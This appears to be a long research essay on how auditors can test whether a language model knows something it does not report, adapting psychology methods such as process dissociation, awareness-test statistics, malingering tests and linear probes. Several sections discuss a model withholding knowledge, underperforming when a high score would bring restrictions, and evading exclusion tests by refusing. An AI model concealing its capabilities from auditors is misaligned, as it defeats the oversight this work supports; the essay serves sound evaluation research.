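An auditor could give the transit model a set of plans that reviewers had already approved or rejected, and ask it to identify each decision and rate its confidence. Suppose the model is right 84 percent of the time and the ratio is 0.5. The accuracy shows that the model has information that predicts reviewers' decisions, whatever its confidence. The low ratio shows that its confidence ratings leave out much of this information. If the model called half of its answers "unsure", 78 percent of those answers would still be right, so the auditor should not treat "unsure" as a sign that the model has no information about reviewers' decisions.

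A low ratio does not show that the model is unable to report the rest of what it knows. The auditor could repeat the test with a different scale, compare the ratings with token probabilities, or train the model to give accurate ratings on unrelated subjects. If the ratio rises, the first result depended partly on how the auditor asked. If it stays low, the auditor can say that the model's confidence did not reflect its knowledge under all the conditions tried. Neither result would show that the model was deliberately hiding anything.

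If the ratio is high, the auditor needs an observer control. The auditor can have a related model, trained without reviewers' decisions, rate the transit model's answers, and then recalculate the ratio from those ratings. If the new ratio is just as high, the transit model's confidence may reflect only how hard each plan is to judge.

The ratio is least useful when the auditor hopes to show that the model knows nothing about reviewers. Then d′ should be close to zero, and dividing by it gives unreliable results. If the true d′ is 0.1, an error of 0.1 in estimating meta-d′ changes the ratio by 1, which is the difference between useless and ideal confidence.

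## Can a system withhold what it has learned when told to?

Process dissociation, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed in 1991, tests whether people can withhold what they know, whereas confidence ratings depend on what people believe about their own answers. Jacoby reasoned that people can use or withhold knowledge they control, but that an automatic influence persists when they try to resist it. For example, someone who has moved house may still drive to the old address by mistake.

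The method compares two versions of one task. Controlled and automatic knowledge lead to the same answer in one version and to different answers in the other. The method doesn't need a pure test of either kind of knowledge, which is an advantage because forced choices and recognition tests probably draw on both.

### Two instructions, two equations

Suppose volunteers read a list of words that includes "motel" and later complete the stem "mot–". Under inclusion instructions, they try to use a word from the list and, if they can't, write the first word that comes to mind. Under exclusion instructions, they must write a word that was not on the list. Those who remember reading "motel" can avoid it, but those who don't may still write it because it comes to mind easily.

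Let C be the probability that a person remembers a listed word and can control its use, and A the probability that the word comes to mind automatically. Mong, McCabe and Clegg (2012), in *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation*, set out the standard equations. Under inclusion, people write a listed word if they remember it, or if they don't remember it but it comes to mind anyway:

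inclusion = C + A(1 − C).

Under exclusion, they write it only if they don't remember it and it comes to mind:

exclusion = A(1 − C).

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C, and rearranging the second gives A:

C = inclusion − exclusion

A = exclusion / (1 − C).

If people complete 60 percent of the stems with listed words under inclusion and 20 percent under exclusion, C is 0.40 and A is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. This value of A alone does not show that reading the list had an automatic effect, because some listed words would have come to mind anyway. Researchers also need to know how often people who never saw the list complete the stems with those words. If they do so a third of the time, the list had no automatic effect.

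The equations assume that C and A are independent, so that a word is equally likely to come to mind automatically whether or not the person remembers reading it. Suppose instead that half of all listed words come to mind automatically, but 90 percent of the remembered ones do. If people remember 20 percent of the words, the equations give A as 0.40 instead of 0.50. If they study for longer and remember 40 percent, the estimate falls to 0.23, although the true value is still 0.50. *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation* reports this pattern in experiments with word stems, where showing the words for longer raised the estimate of deliberate memory but lowered the estimate of automatic influence.

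### Avoiding a hidden sequence

Psychologists who study implicit learning have mostly used process dissociation with the task Reed and Johnson used, in which people press keys to follow a mark around a screen. Schwarb and Schumacher (2012), in *Generalized lessons about sequence learning*, trace this task to a 1987 experiment by Nissen and Bullemer, in which the mark could appear in four positions. People who saw the positions in a repeating sequence became faster than people who saw them in random order. Eleven of the 12 people in the sequence group noticed that there was a sequence, but amnesic patients learned it without noticing.

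Later researchers chose sequences that are harder to notice, such as 3-4-2-3-1-2-1-4-3-2-4-1. Position 1 can be followed by 2, 3 or 4, depending on which position came before it. All four positions appear equally often, so people can't get faster just by learning which is most common.

In 2001 Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans gave 24 students 1,440 trials with a sequence of this kind. For half the students, the next mark appeared as soon as they pressed a key. The others had a quarter-second pause, which the researchers expected to help them become aware of the sequence. When the sequence changed without warning, reaction times rose by 100 milliseconds in the group with the pause and 68 milliseconds in the group without it, so both groups had learned something.

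Destrebecqz and Cleeremans then told the students that there had been a pattern. The students pressed keys freely, first to produce a sequence as much like it as possible and then to produce one that avoided it. The researchers measured the proportion of three-position runs that came from the training sequence. The students could not press the same key twice in a row, so random pressing would score about 0.33.

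Destrebecqz and Cleeremans compared the scores without using Jacoby's equations. But their test statistics imply the inclusion scores below, from which the equations give C and A.

| Group | Inclusion | Exclusion | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pause | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Without pause | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

On these figures, the pause gave the students more control over what they had learned but did not change how much it influenced them automatically. The group without the pause kept producing the training sequence when told to avoid it. These students also could not tell parts of it from parts of another sequence, even with a ten-dollar prize for the best performer. Curran (2001), in *Implicit learning revealed by the method of opposition*, called the evidence for learning without awareness compelling.

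However, the experiment was small, with 12 students in each group. When told to avoid the training sequence, those without the pause produced an average of 37.7 runs from it, compared with 31.6 from a sequence they had never practised. This difference was significant in a one-sided test but would have missed the conventional threshold in the usual two-sided test.

### What happened when others tried it

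Wilkinson and Shanks could not reproduce the result in 2004. They found that people trained without a pause could have conscious access to what they had learned, according to Stefaniak, Willems and colleagues (2008). Fu, Dienes and Fu (2010) report that Norman, Price and Duff did not reproduce the crucial findings in 2006 either.

The form of the test may explain part of the disagreement. *Measuring strategic control in implicit learning* describes a cued version in which people see a few positions and choose the next one, instead of producing a long sequence freely. In *Distorted estimates of implicit and explicit learning*, Stahl, Barth and Haider (2015) suggest this difference as one possible reason for the failure to replicate, and note an argument by Fu and colleagues that the cued version may be less sensitive.

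In 2008, Fu, Fu and Dienes found that people told to avoid the training sequence still produced it more often than baseline, but that offering a reward moved their scores towards baseline. Some of the influence that seems automatic may therefore come from people not trying hard enough to avoid the sequence.

Stahl and colleagues tested whether the method gives the right answer when there is no sequence to learn. Some of their 190 volunteers practised with random positions or with shuffled sets of positions. Others did only 20 practice trials and had to imagine they had been trained on a sequence. Everyone then tried to reproduce the supposed sequence and to avoid it. Jacoby's equations wrongly indicated that the volunteers had both controlled and automatic knowledge of it.

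People's habit of avoiding reversals, such as 1-3-1, explains much of this result. The sequence shown in practice contained no reversals, and people tended to avoid them even if they had barely practised. With six positions and no repeats, someone who presses keys at random picks the "correct" next position one time in five. Someone who also avoids reversals is right one time in four, without having learned anything. People avoided reversals more under inclusion than under exclusion, which looks like control over learned knowledge. When Stahl and colleagues left out the reversals, the difference between the two instructions disappeared.

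The group that saw shuffled positions still scored higher than the random group when producing positions freely. These volunteers had seen some positions more often than others and responded faster to those positions. They may have learned which positions were more common, but they had not learned a sequence.

### Does control stay the same?

The equations also assume that C and A have the same values under both instructions. But people may find it easier to use a remembered fragment than to keep avoiding it for 96 key presses. Barth, Stahl and Haider (2019) tested the method's assumptions in *Assumptions of the Process-Dissociation Procedure Are Violated in Implicit Sequence Learning* and concluded that they do not hold for this task.

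The scores of the students with the pause show how much this could matter. Suppose these students had no implicit knowledge, so that A was simply the guessing rate of 0.33. If they used controlled knowledge 34 percent of the time under inclusion and 4 percent of the time under exclusion, their scores would be

inclusion = 0.34 + 0.33 × 0.66 = 0.56

exclusion = 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32.

These are the scores in the table. The equations convert them into an A of 0.42, which suggests implicit knowledge even though there is none in this example.

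Incomplete control cannot explain the result for the students without the pause in the same way. If people have only controlled knowledge and sometimes fail to use it, their exclusion score can rise to the guessing rate of 0.33 but not above it, and these students scored 0.40. It is therefore safer to compare the exclusion score directly with a baseline, as Destrebecqz and Cleeremans did, than to calculate A. This comparison still fails if people ignore the instruction and produce what they know, because their exclusion score then rises towards their inclusion score.

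In *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Sequence Learning*, Barth (2019) concludes that studies using the method do not firmly establish two separable kinds of learning. I think this is fair, though it leaves open whether there are two kinds.

### Attempts to repair the method

Mong and colleagues changed the test from producing a sequence to recognising one. Their 46 students practised one sequence, took a short break and practised another. Under inclusion instructions, they were to call a sequence "old" if it came from either half of the experiment. Under exclusion instructions, they were to do so only if it came from a particular half. Accepting a sequence from the wrong half counted as automatic influence, because it suggested that the sequence felt familiar but the student couldn't remember which half it came from. The estimates suggested that both controlled and automatic processes contributed.

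Unlike free production, this design ensures that everyone encounters the relevant sequences during the test. But a student might remember a sequence and forget which half it came from, and the equations would count this as automatic influence. Mong and colleagues cite Yonelinas and Jacoby, who concluded that such partial memories are too rare to be a major concern.

Another solution is to replace the theoretical guessing rate with performance on a comparison sequence that nobody has practised. This helps only if people's habits favour neither the practised sequence nor the comparison sequence. Pasquali (2018) acknowledges that such comparison sequences are often difficult to design.

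Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Process Dissociation Procedure by Behavioral and Neuroimaging Data*, proposed changing the equations. One of their groups scored at chance under inclusion but produced the sequence more often than chance when told to avoid it. Under the original equations, an inclusion score of 0.33 and an exclusion score of 0.40, for example, would make C −0.07, which is impossible for a probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggested that some automatic knowledge helps people follow the instructions and some hinders them. This fits their results, but a researcher can't work out from two scores how much of the helpful knowledge is automatic rather than controlled.

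Even with these repairs, people can pass the exclusion test with a trick that requires no knowledge of the sequence. *Manipulating the Rapid Consolidation Periods in a Learning Task Affects General Skills* reports dropping 13 people because they pressed only repeated keys or back-and-forth pairs when told to avoid the sequence. A language model can likewise pass an exclusion test by refusing to answer, which doesn't show what it knows.

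### Telling a language model to ignore something

Researchers do not appear to have published a full process-dissociation study of a language model. The nearest experiments tell models to disregard information, or measure how earlier text influences later answers, but do not combine inclusion and exclusion conditions.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, two models that newer ones have since overtaken. They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. In each scenario, the model had to make a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Eight versions of each scenario differed only in the person's race and gender. Another version left out both, and a fresh copy of the model answered it. This blinded copy's answer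 shows what the same decision-maker would have decided without the information, which no experiment on people can show.

The table shows how far the models' answers were from the blinded copy's, measured as the average difference in the log odds of "yes". A difference of 1.34 means the odds differ by a factor of about 4, and a difference of 3.85 means they differ by a factor of about 47.

| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
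|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction made the answers less like those of the blinded copy. The instructions partly reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, although both models still favoured Black people. Both effects can occur together because an instruction that makes "yes" more likely for everyone can reduce the differences between groups while moving each answer further from the blinded copy's.

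Persistent automatic influence cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not reverse the direction of a bias. In a scenario about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default, but it favoured women by a larger margin when told to answer as if it did not know the person's race and gender. When judging disputes between the user and another person, it usually sided with the user, but it favoured the other person on average when told not to be sycophantic, meaning not to favour the user.

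The models may have failed because they could not work out what they would have said without the information. Christian and Mazor tested this indirectly by giving the models the blinded copy's answer to each scenario. The models mostly adopted it, and their decisions no longer significantly favoured any group, so they could give an unbiased answer once they were given one. People have the same difficulty. Research on hindsight bias shows that once they know how something turned out, they can't accurately estimate what they would have expected beforehand.

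This experiment is not process dissociation, because it had no condition in which the models were told to use race and gender as much as they could. The information was also in the prompt, so the results don't show whether a model can set aside something it learned in training.

### Repetition in 15 models

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) looked for automatic influence by measuring how repeating a word affects a model's answers, an effect psychologists call repetition priming. They tested 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Seven were base models, which had no post-training, and eight were post-trained. The models classified words such as "tiger" as living or nonliving. Each word appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances.

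By the fourth appearance, the log odds of the correct answer rose by 5.0 to 6.9 in the base models, regardless of how many words separated the appearances. Most of the post-trained models improved less, and their improvement generally shrank as the gap grew. Two post-trained models became less likely to give the correct answer. Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, while post-trained models use controlled processing.

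Ren and Wang use "controlled" for an effect that depends on context, which differs from its meaning in Jacoby's method. They never asked a model to withhold anything. Their closest test to exclusion reversed the labels partway through, so that living things changed from "A" to "B". If "tiger" had become automatically linked to "A", repeating it should have made the new correct answer less likely. Repetition still significantly helped in three of the seven base models. This suggests that repetition made the word itself easier to classify, but it doesn't show that an old answer persisted against an instruction.

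Much of the effect may also be copying, because the model's earlier answer to "tiger" was still in its prompt. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the improvement in base models fell to about 15 percent of its original size. They also ablated ten attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the word being processed. In the base version of LLaMA 3, this reduced the improvement from 6.9 to 2.6, while ablating random heads reduced it only to 6.1. In the post-trained version, ablating the selected heads made almost no difference.

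The results do, however, give reason to question the assumption that A stays the same under different instructions. With the earlier answers hidden, seven of the eight post-trained models became less likely to classify repeated words correctly. Changing the surrounding text reversed an influence that was supposed to be a stable property of the repeated word. Inclusion and exclusion instructions also change the text a model processes, so A may differ between them.

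### Automatic influence or disobedience?

A model that keeps producing what it was told to avoid may be unable to suppress it, or may simply be bad at following instructions. Suppose a model follows the exclusion instruction with probability f and otherwise answers as it would under inclusion. The exclusion equation becomes

exclusion = A(1 − C) + (1 − f)C.

If C is 0.60, A is 0.20 and f is 0.50, the model scores 0.68 under inclusion and 0.38 under exclusion. Jacoby's equations would give C as 0.30 and A as 0.54, so most of the model's knowledge would appear to be automatic when it is really under control. If researchers know f, they can recover the correct value:

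C = (inclusion − exclusion) / f = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

One way to estimate f is to state a similar rule in the prompt and tell the model not to follow it. The model needs no hidden knowledge to comply, so if it breaks this instruction half of the time, f is about 0.50. The estimate may not apply exactly to learned rules, since mentioning a pattern can make the model more likely to produce it, and a rule learned in training may be harder to avoid than one in the prompt. But if a model reliably avoids the stated rule and not the learned one, a general failure to follow instructions is unlikely to explain the difference.

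As with forced choice, the test needs a related model that has not learned the relevant information. That model's score under the same instructions is a baseline that includes the model's habits and the effect of the instructions' wording. Researchers can compare the two models' exclusion scores directly, without assuming that C and A are independent or constant. They can also compute the scores from token probabilities, which avoids the noise of sampling a few answers.

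An auditor could ask the transit model for plans that reviewers will like, and then for plans that use nothing it has learned about reviewers. Suppose tidy maps appear in 70 percent of the model's plans under the first instruction and 60 percent under the second, but in 30 percent of the untrained copy's plans under both. The model has then learned to draw tidy maps, and most of the effect remains when it is told to ignore what it learned about reviewers. To check whether the model is disobeying, the auditor can tell it to leave tidy maps out. If it does so reliably, it can follow the instruction when the instruction names what to avoid. It may still not know that its tidy maps come from what it learned about reviewers.

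The auditor should also ask for plans that reviewers will reject. If tidy maps then appear in 10 percent of the transit model's plans but still in 30 percent of the copy's, the difference shows that the transit model has learned that reviewers like tidy maps. If the two models score the same under every instruction, the test has found no sign of this knowledge, though deliberate concealment could produce the same result.

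## What does a failed test of knowledge prove?

A failed test of knowledge can mean that the knowledge is missing or that the test was too weak to detect it. Psychologists often conclude that people are unaware of what they have learned because they fail a test that asks them to report it. An auditor may likewise conclude that a model lacks some knowledge because every attempt to elicit it fails. Both conclusions rest on a null result, a score that does not differ significantly from chance.

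The same statistical faults therefore undermine both conclusions. A psychologist who misses reportable knowledge will mistake it for implicit knowledge, while an auditor who misses a model's knowledge of reviewers will trust the model's plans too much.

### Short tests of awareness

In a task called contextual cueing, volunteers search a screen for a T among many L's. Some arrangements repeat, and volunteers gradually get faster at finding the T in these than in new ones. Afterwards, the experimenters show both kinds and ask which ones look familiar. If the volunteers' answers are not significantly better than chance, researchers usually call the learning implicit.

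Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 of these studies, which contained 181 tests of awareness. The result was not significant in 78.5 percent of the tests. The other 21.5 percent were significant, but only about 5 percent should have been by chance if people had no awareness. Among the 96 tests reported in enough detail, people's average advantage over chance was 0.31 standard deviations. It was still 0.16, and clearly above zero, after they removed every test that was significant on its own.

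The tests had too little power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. Half of them used 16 people or fewer. With 16 people and a true effect of 0.31, power is about 21 percent, which matches the proportion of significant results. A study would need 84 people to reach 80 percent power.

The tests were also short. A typical experiment measures more than 500 searches but rarely includes more than 40 recognition trials. Smyth and Shanks found that the result of one awareness measure was not significant after 24 trials but was significant after 96. People may also know very little. Someone who recognises 2 of 12 repeated arrangements and guesses the rest will call about 58 percent of the repeated ones familiar, compared with 50 percent of the new ones. *The effect of task-irrelevant objects in spatial contextual cueing* reports a similar gap, 48.3 against 40.2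 percent, which became clear when the researchers pooled data from 50 people across several experiments.

Some researchers doubt that contextual cueing depends on reportable knowledge. *Task-based memory systems in contextual-cueing of visual search and explicit recognition* cites experiments by Colagiuri and Livesey, who found no relationship between cueing and awareness in very large samples. Large samples address the concern about statistical power, but an unreliable test of either cueing or awareness would still weaken the measured correlation between them.

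An auditor with a short quiz is in a similar position. Suppose the transit model is right 60 percent of the time when asked which of two plans reviewers approved. On 24 questions, it needs at least 17 correct answers to score significantly above chance, and it has only a 19 percent chance of doing so. With 96 questions, the chance of a significant score rises to about 59 percent.

### Choosing the "unaware" people afterwards

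When a group shows some awareness overall, researchers often exclude everyone who scored above chance on the awareness test and analyse the rest. If the remaining people still show an effect in performance, it looks like learning without awareness. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) shows that this procedure can create the effect by itself.

The cause is regression to the mean. Whenever two measures correlate imperfectly, people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other. Shanks demonstrates it with a model in which all knowledge is of one kind, s, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1:

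performance = 100s + 30e₁

awareness = 0.3s + e₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a simulation of 200 people, the average performance effect was 101 milliseconds. Among those with awareness scores of zero or below, it was 64 milliseconds, even though the model contains no unconscious knowledge.

Some of these people scored low because they knew little, but many were unlucky on the awareness test. The equations imply that the selected people have an average s of about 0.72. On a second awareness test with fresh errors, they should average 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.2, whereas people with no awareness would average zero.

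Shanks checked this prediction with data from 40 people who had done the search task. In the awareness test, they guessed which quarter of the screen had held the T, so chance was 25 percent. Fourteen people scored at or below chance on the first half of the test, yet they had found the T 116 milliseconds faster in repeated arrangements. On the second half, nine of the fourteen improved and only two got worse. Scores on the two halves correlated at just 0.37, so a low score on one half did not reliably show what a person knew.

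Shanks also re-examined a well-known claim that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. Sklar and colleagues hid sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" from view and found that people then read the right answer aloud slightly faster than a wrong one. But 34 of the 42 volunteers scored above chance when asked about the hidden digits. The claim depended on excluding 25 people and finding an effect in the other 17. Regression to the mean could explain that effect, though only barely. It predicts a smaller effect in the 17 than in the whole group, and theirs was slightly larger, but the difference could be luck. Shanks adds that data consistent with regression do not rule out unconscious arithmetic.

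The guessing criterion has the same weakness, because it selects trials by what people say about them. Suppose a hidden shape speeds responses by 100 milliseconds when a person sees it and not at all otherwise. The person sees it on half of the trials and gives the wrong report on 10 percent of both the seen and the unseen trials. The person then did see the shape on one in ten of the trials reported as unseen, so those trials show an average effect of 10 milliseconds.

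Shanks recommends selecting people with one measure of awareness and checking them with another. The two measures could simply be the odd and even questions of a single test. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* also argues for stricter standards, and notes that research on unconscious cognition has twice lost its reputation after critics exposed lax methods.

Developers can make this mistake without noticing. They might train ten versions of the transit model, give each a 50-question test about reviewers, and release the one with the lowest score because it seems to know least. If all ten would get 60 percent right in the long run, the lowest score will average about 49 percent. On new questions, the chosen version would average 60 percent, like the others.

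### A clear effect beside an unclear one

Even without selection, a significant effect in performance and a null result in report do not show that performance reveals more knowledge than report does. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, explain why using the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, and the standard deviation within each sex is about 400 grams. The d′ is therefore 100/400 = 0.25, which means that someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right about 55 percent of the time.

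Now suppose a researcher weighs 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys and compares the averages. The difference is nearly ten times its standard error. Averaging thousands of measurements makes a weak signal clear without making any single measurement more informative. The clear difference and the poor guesses come from the same weights, so the contrast between them doesn't show that the scales contain knowledge the guesser lacks.

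Ten Brinke and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2014. When their volunteers judged whether suspects in videos were lying, they were right 49.6 percent of the time. They also responded faster to words such as "deceitful" after a hidden picture of a lying suspect. The researchers concluded that people detect lies better unconsciously than consciously. Franz and von Luxburg then used each reaction time to guess whether the suspect had lied. These guesses were right 50.6 percent of the time, not significantly better than the volunteers' own judgements.

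The remedy is to calculate sensitivity (d′) for both measures and test the difference. For contextual cueing, researchers can classify a search as involving a repeated arrangement if it was faster than that person's median. They can then use the hits and false alarms to calculate a d′ for reaction times and compare it with the d′ for recognition.

*No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition* (Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues, 2023) applied such comparisons to 20 studies. In the experiment that introduced the recognition test, people found the T 50 milliseconds faster in repeated arrangements. The estimated d′ was 0.24 for reaction times and 0.11 for recognition, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Nineteen of the 20 studies gave no evidence that reaction times were more sensitive, although Meyen and colleagues had made several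 choices that favoured finding such a difference.

Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, found the same problem in brain-scan studies. They reanalysed 80 conditions from 16 studies that had claimed unconscious processing, and only eight conditions showed greater sensitivity in brain activity than in people's answers.

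A failed comparison does not prove that all the knowledge was reportable, because reaction times and brain scans are noisy measures. Some comparisons do succeed. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* describes an experiment based on the hidden shapes of Vorberg and colleagues, in which participants trained extensively on the awareness task. Three of six people showed greater sensitivity to hidden arrows in their responses than in their answers when asked about them. This supports unconscious priming if the awareness task was at least as sensitive as the priming task.

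An auditor can make the same mistake as ten Brinke. Suppose the transit model draws tidy maps in 53 percent of plans for human reviewers and 50 percent of plans for a computer. With 10,000 plans of each kind, the difference is over four times its standard error. Yet someone who used the maps to guess which plans were for people would be right only 51.5 percent of the time. If the model also scores at chance on a 24-question quiz about reviewers, the auditor has not shown that the model knows more than it can report.

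### Evidence for no effect

Longer tests help in two ways. They raise power, and they make scores more reliable. If a test has a reliability of r, the standard formula for a test k times as long is

new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Half of the awareness test in Shanks's example had a reliability of 0.37, so a test four times as long should reach about 0.70.

A report of a null result should also state which effects the result excludes. If the transit model gets 52 of 100 two-way questions right, its true accuracy is below about 60 percent with 95 percent confidence, so it could still have useful knowledge. An auditor using an equivalence bound decides beforehand on an accuracy below which any knowledge would be too small to matter, and accepts the model as close enough to chance only if the upper confidence limit falls below that bound. With a bound of 55 percent, the test needs about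 620 questions to give a model that is guessing an 80 percent chance of being accepted.

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here some knowledge and none. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for knowledge and a value below one-third is substantial evidence against it. For 52 correct answers out of 100, the Bayes factor for 60 percent accuracy over guessing is

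(0.6⁵² × 0.4⁴⁸) / 0.5¹⁰⁰ = 0.29.

The score is therefore about three and a half times as probable if the model is guessing. But the same calculation gives a Bayes factor of only 0.90 for 55 percent accuracy over guessing, which is hardly any evidence. The auditor has to specify how much knowledge would matter before using a Bayes factor as evidence that the model lacks it.

When Vadillo and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the 96 awareness tests, more of them favoured no awareness than awareness. However, none of the results for no awareness was strong evidence, while several of those for awareness were. They suggest that researchers keep testing until the Bayes factor is above 10 or below one-tenth. The later comparison of reaction times with recognition gave more decisive results. Of 56 conditions, 28 provided substantial evidence against an advantage for reaction times, 24 were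 inconclusive and 4 favoured such an advantage.

### No successes in 60 attempts

Some tests have no chance level to beat. An auditor may ask a model to describe a reviewer's habits and find that it never does. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves open:

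p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049.

A model that succeeds about 5 percent of the time could fail 60 times in a row. For larger numbers of attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest success rate that is still plausible if they all fail.

| Independent attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

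A rate of 5 percent may sound negligible, but it would produce 50 successes in 1,000 uses.

Repeated prompts to one model are rarely independent, as this calculation requires. If the software always picks the most probable token, asking the same question 60 times usually produces the same answer 60 times, so the auditor has effectively made one attempt. With random sampling, the 60 answers set a limit on how often the model succeeds at that question in that wording. They are little evidence about other wordings, and wording made a large difference when Qwen had to detect injected concepts.

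Suppose the auditor asks six questions ten times each, and all 60 attempts fail. If each question either brings out the knowledge every time or never does, this counts as only six failures. The highest plausible share of questions that would bring out the knowledge is then 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39 percent.

Using 60 different questions is better, but the same model answers all of them. Unlike 60 people with separate memories, it could fail every question because of a single habit acquired in post-training, such as declining to discuss individuals. The limit also applies only to questions like those the auditor asked. A user who searches for wording that works may find it quickly, even if a random question would almost always fail.

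### Scoring worse than chance

Better statistics can show that a model's score is close to chance, but not whether the model is unable to do better or is withholding what it knows. Psychologists face this problem with people who may be feigning memory loss, for instance to win compensation. One solution is to show the person 100 pictures, then show each one again beside a new picture and ask which one they saw before.

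Someone who remembers nothing should get about 50 right. Someone who wants to appear forgetful may choose the wrong picture on purpose, but can do so only by recognising the right one. If a person recognises a proportion k of the pictures, deliberately gets those wrong and guesses the rest, the expected score is

(1 − k) / 2.

On a two-choice test, a person who recognises 30 percent of the pictures, hides it by answering those wrongly, and guesses the rest will score about 35 out of 100. Honest guessing produces a score of 35 or lower only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the low score is strong evidence of memory. Similarly, leaving tidy maps out of plans meant to fail would show that the transit model has knowledge of reviewers.

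The test catches only people who hide their knowledge by giving so many wrong answers that they score well below chance. Someone who deliberately answers half of the questions correctly gets the same score as someone who is guessing. Examiners who test many people also need to interpret low scores carefully, since about one in 570 honest guessers will score 35 or lower out of 100.

When a language model scores far below chance on varied questions, the score shows that its answers depend on something related to the right ones, but not that the model intends to hide anything. For example, Llama-3.3-70B did worse than chance at detecting injected concepts after Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it their explanatory document. Nobody had given the model a reason to conceal anything, although an examiner who applied the rule for feigned memory loss might have suspected concealment.

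A model can also score below chance because it has learned something false. Nobody has a mistaken belief about which of two unfamiliar pictures they saw a minute ago, but a model asked about reviewers may have learned a common misconception from its training text. If it expects reviewers to prefer detailed maps and they prefer simple ones, it will repeatedly choose wrongly while answering as well as it can. To check for this, the auditor can give the same questions to a related model that never trained on reviewers' decisions. If that model scores just as low, the errors probably come from a shared misconception. As with any forced choice, the auditor should also balance the position of the right answers.

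A model can withhold knowledge without scoring below chance. It may refuse every question, or always choose the first plan, which gives exactly 50 percent when half of the right answers come first. The auditor can instead vary the model's incentives, as Shanks and Johnstone did when they paid volunteers for correct answers. The auditor could tell the model in some conversations that a high score will lead to further restrictions on it, and in others that the score has no consequences. If accuracy is reliably lower when a high score would bring restrictions, the lower score understates what the model can do. If accuracy stays at chance under both instructions, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may respond the same way to any question that looks like a test.

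## Can looking inside the network settle the matter?

When a model's answers to an auditor's questions are no better than chance, the auditor can still examine the network itself, which can reveal information that the answers don't. With full access, the auditor can record every number the network computes, change any of them and run it again. Psychologists can scan a volunteer's brain, but they can't remove a single idea and see what changes. The results from examining a network are easy to misread, though, and three studies from 2026 that compared probes with models' own answers had different results.

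### How to train a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the transit model's activity contains information about reviewers' decisions. The auditor runs the model on 1,000 plans that reviewers approved or rejected, and records the activity h at one layer each time. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results (written w · h) and turns the total into a probability:

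probability of approval = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

The auditor adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit 800 of the plans, then tests the probe on the other 200. Only the score on those 200 counts, because a layer may contain thousands of numbers, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always fit 900 examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

Even if a probe scores well on new plans, that doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a network has just two internal numbers, a and b. It draws a tidy map whenever a is above zero, and changing b would not affect anything it does. If b happens to be high for plans that reviewers approved and low for the rest, a probe that reads b will still identify the approved plans every time.

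### Controls

To check for luck, the auditor can shuffle the labels among the plans and refit the probe, perhaps 200 times. If the real score beats all 200 scores from shuffled labels, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Shuffling does not rule out memorisation. If the training and test plans come from the same 20 cities, the probe may only have learned which cities' plans tend to pass. A stricter control gives each city a random label and uses that label in both sets. A probe that predicts these labels can memorise cities, so its score on reviewers' decisions may also come from memorisation.

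A large enough probe could also learn to judge plans from scratch, because the model's first layers encode the plan. The auditor would then credit the model with knowledge it lacks. Simple probes reduce this risk. The auditor can also train the same probe on a copy of the model trained without reviewers' decisions and compare the scores.

To test for use, the auditor has to change the activity. Let u be the probe's weights rescaled to length one. The ablation

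h′ = h − (u · h)u

removes the part of the activity that the probe reads. Alternatively, the auditor can steer the model by adding a multiple of u, as in concept injection. Suppose tidy maps appear in 70 percent of plans, and ablating u reduces this to 30 percent, while removing equal amounts of activity along random directions has no effect. The model was then using something that lies along u.

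If the ablation changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that networks sometimes compensate when researchers disable a component, so disabling a part that was in use can have little effect.

### The right word behind a wrong answer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model gives the wrong answalthough the right one is in its prompt. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after hundreds of filler tokens, sets KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, it asks for KEY1. When the models failed, they usually gave one of the other possible words.

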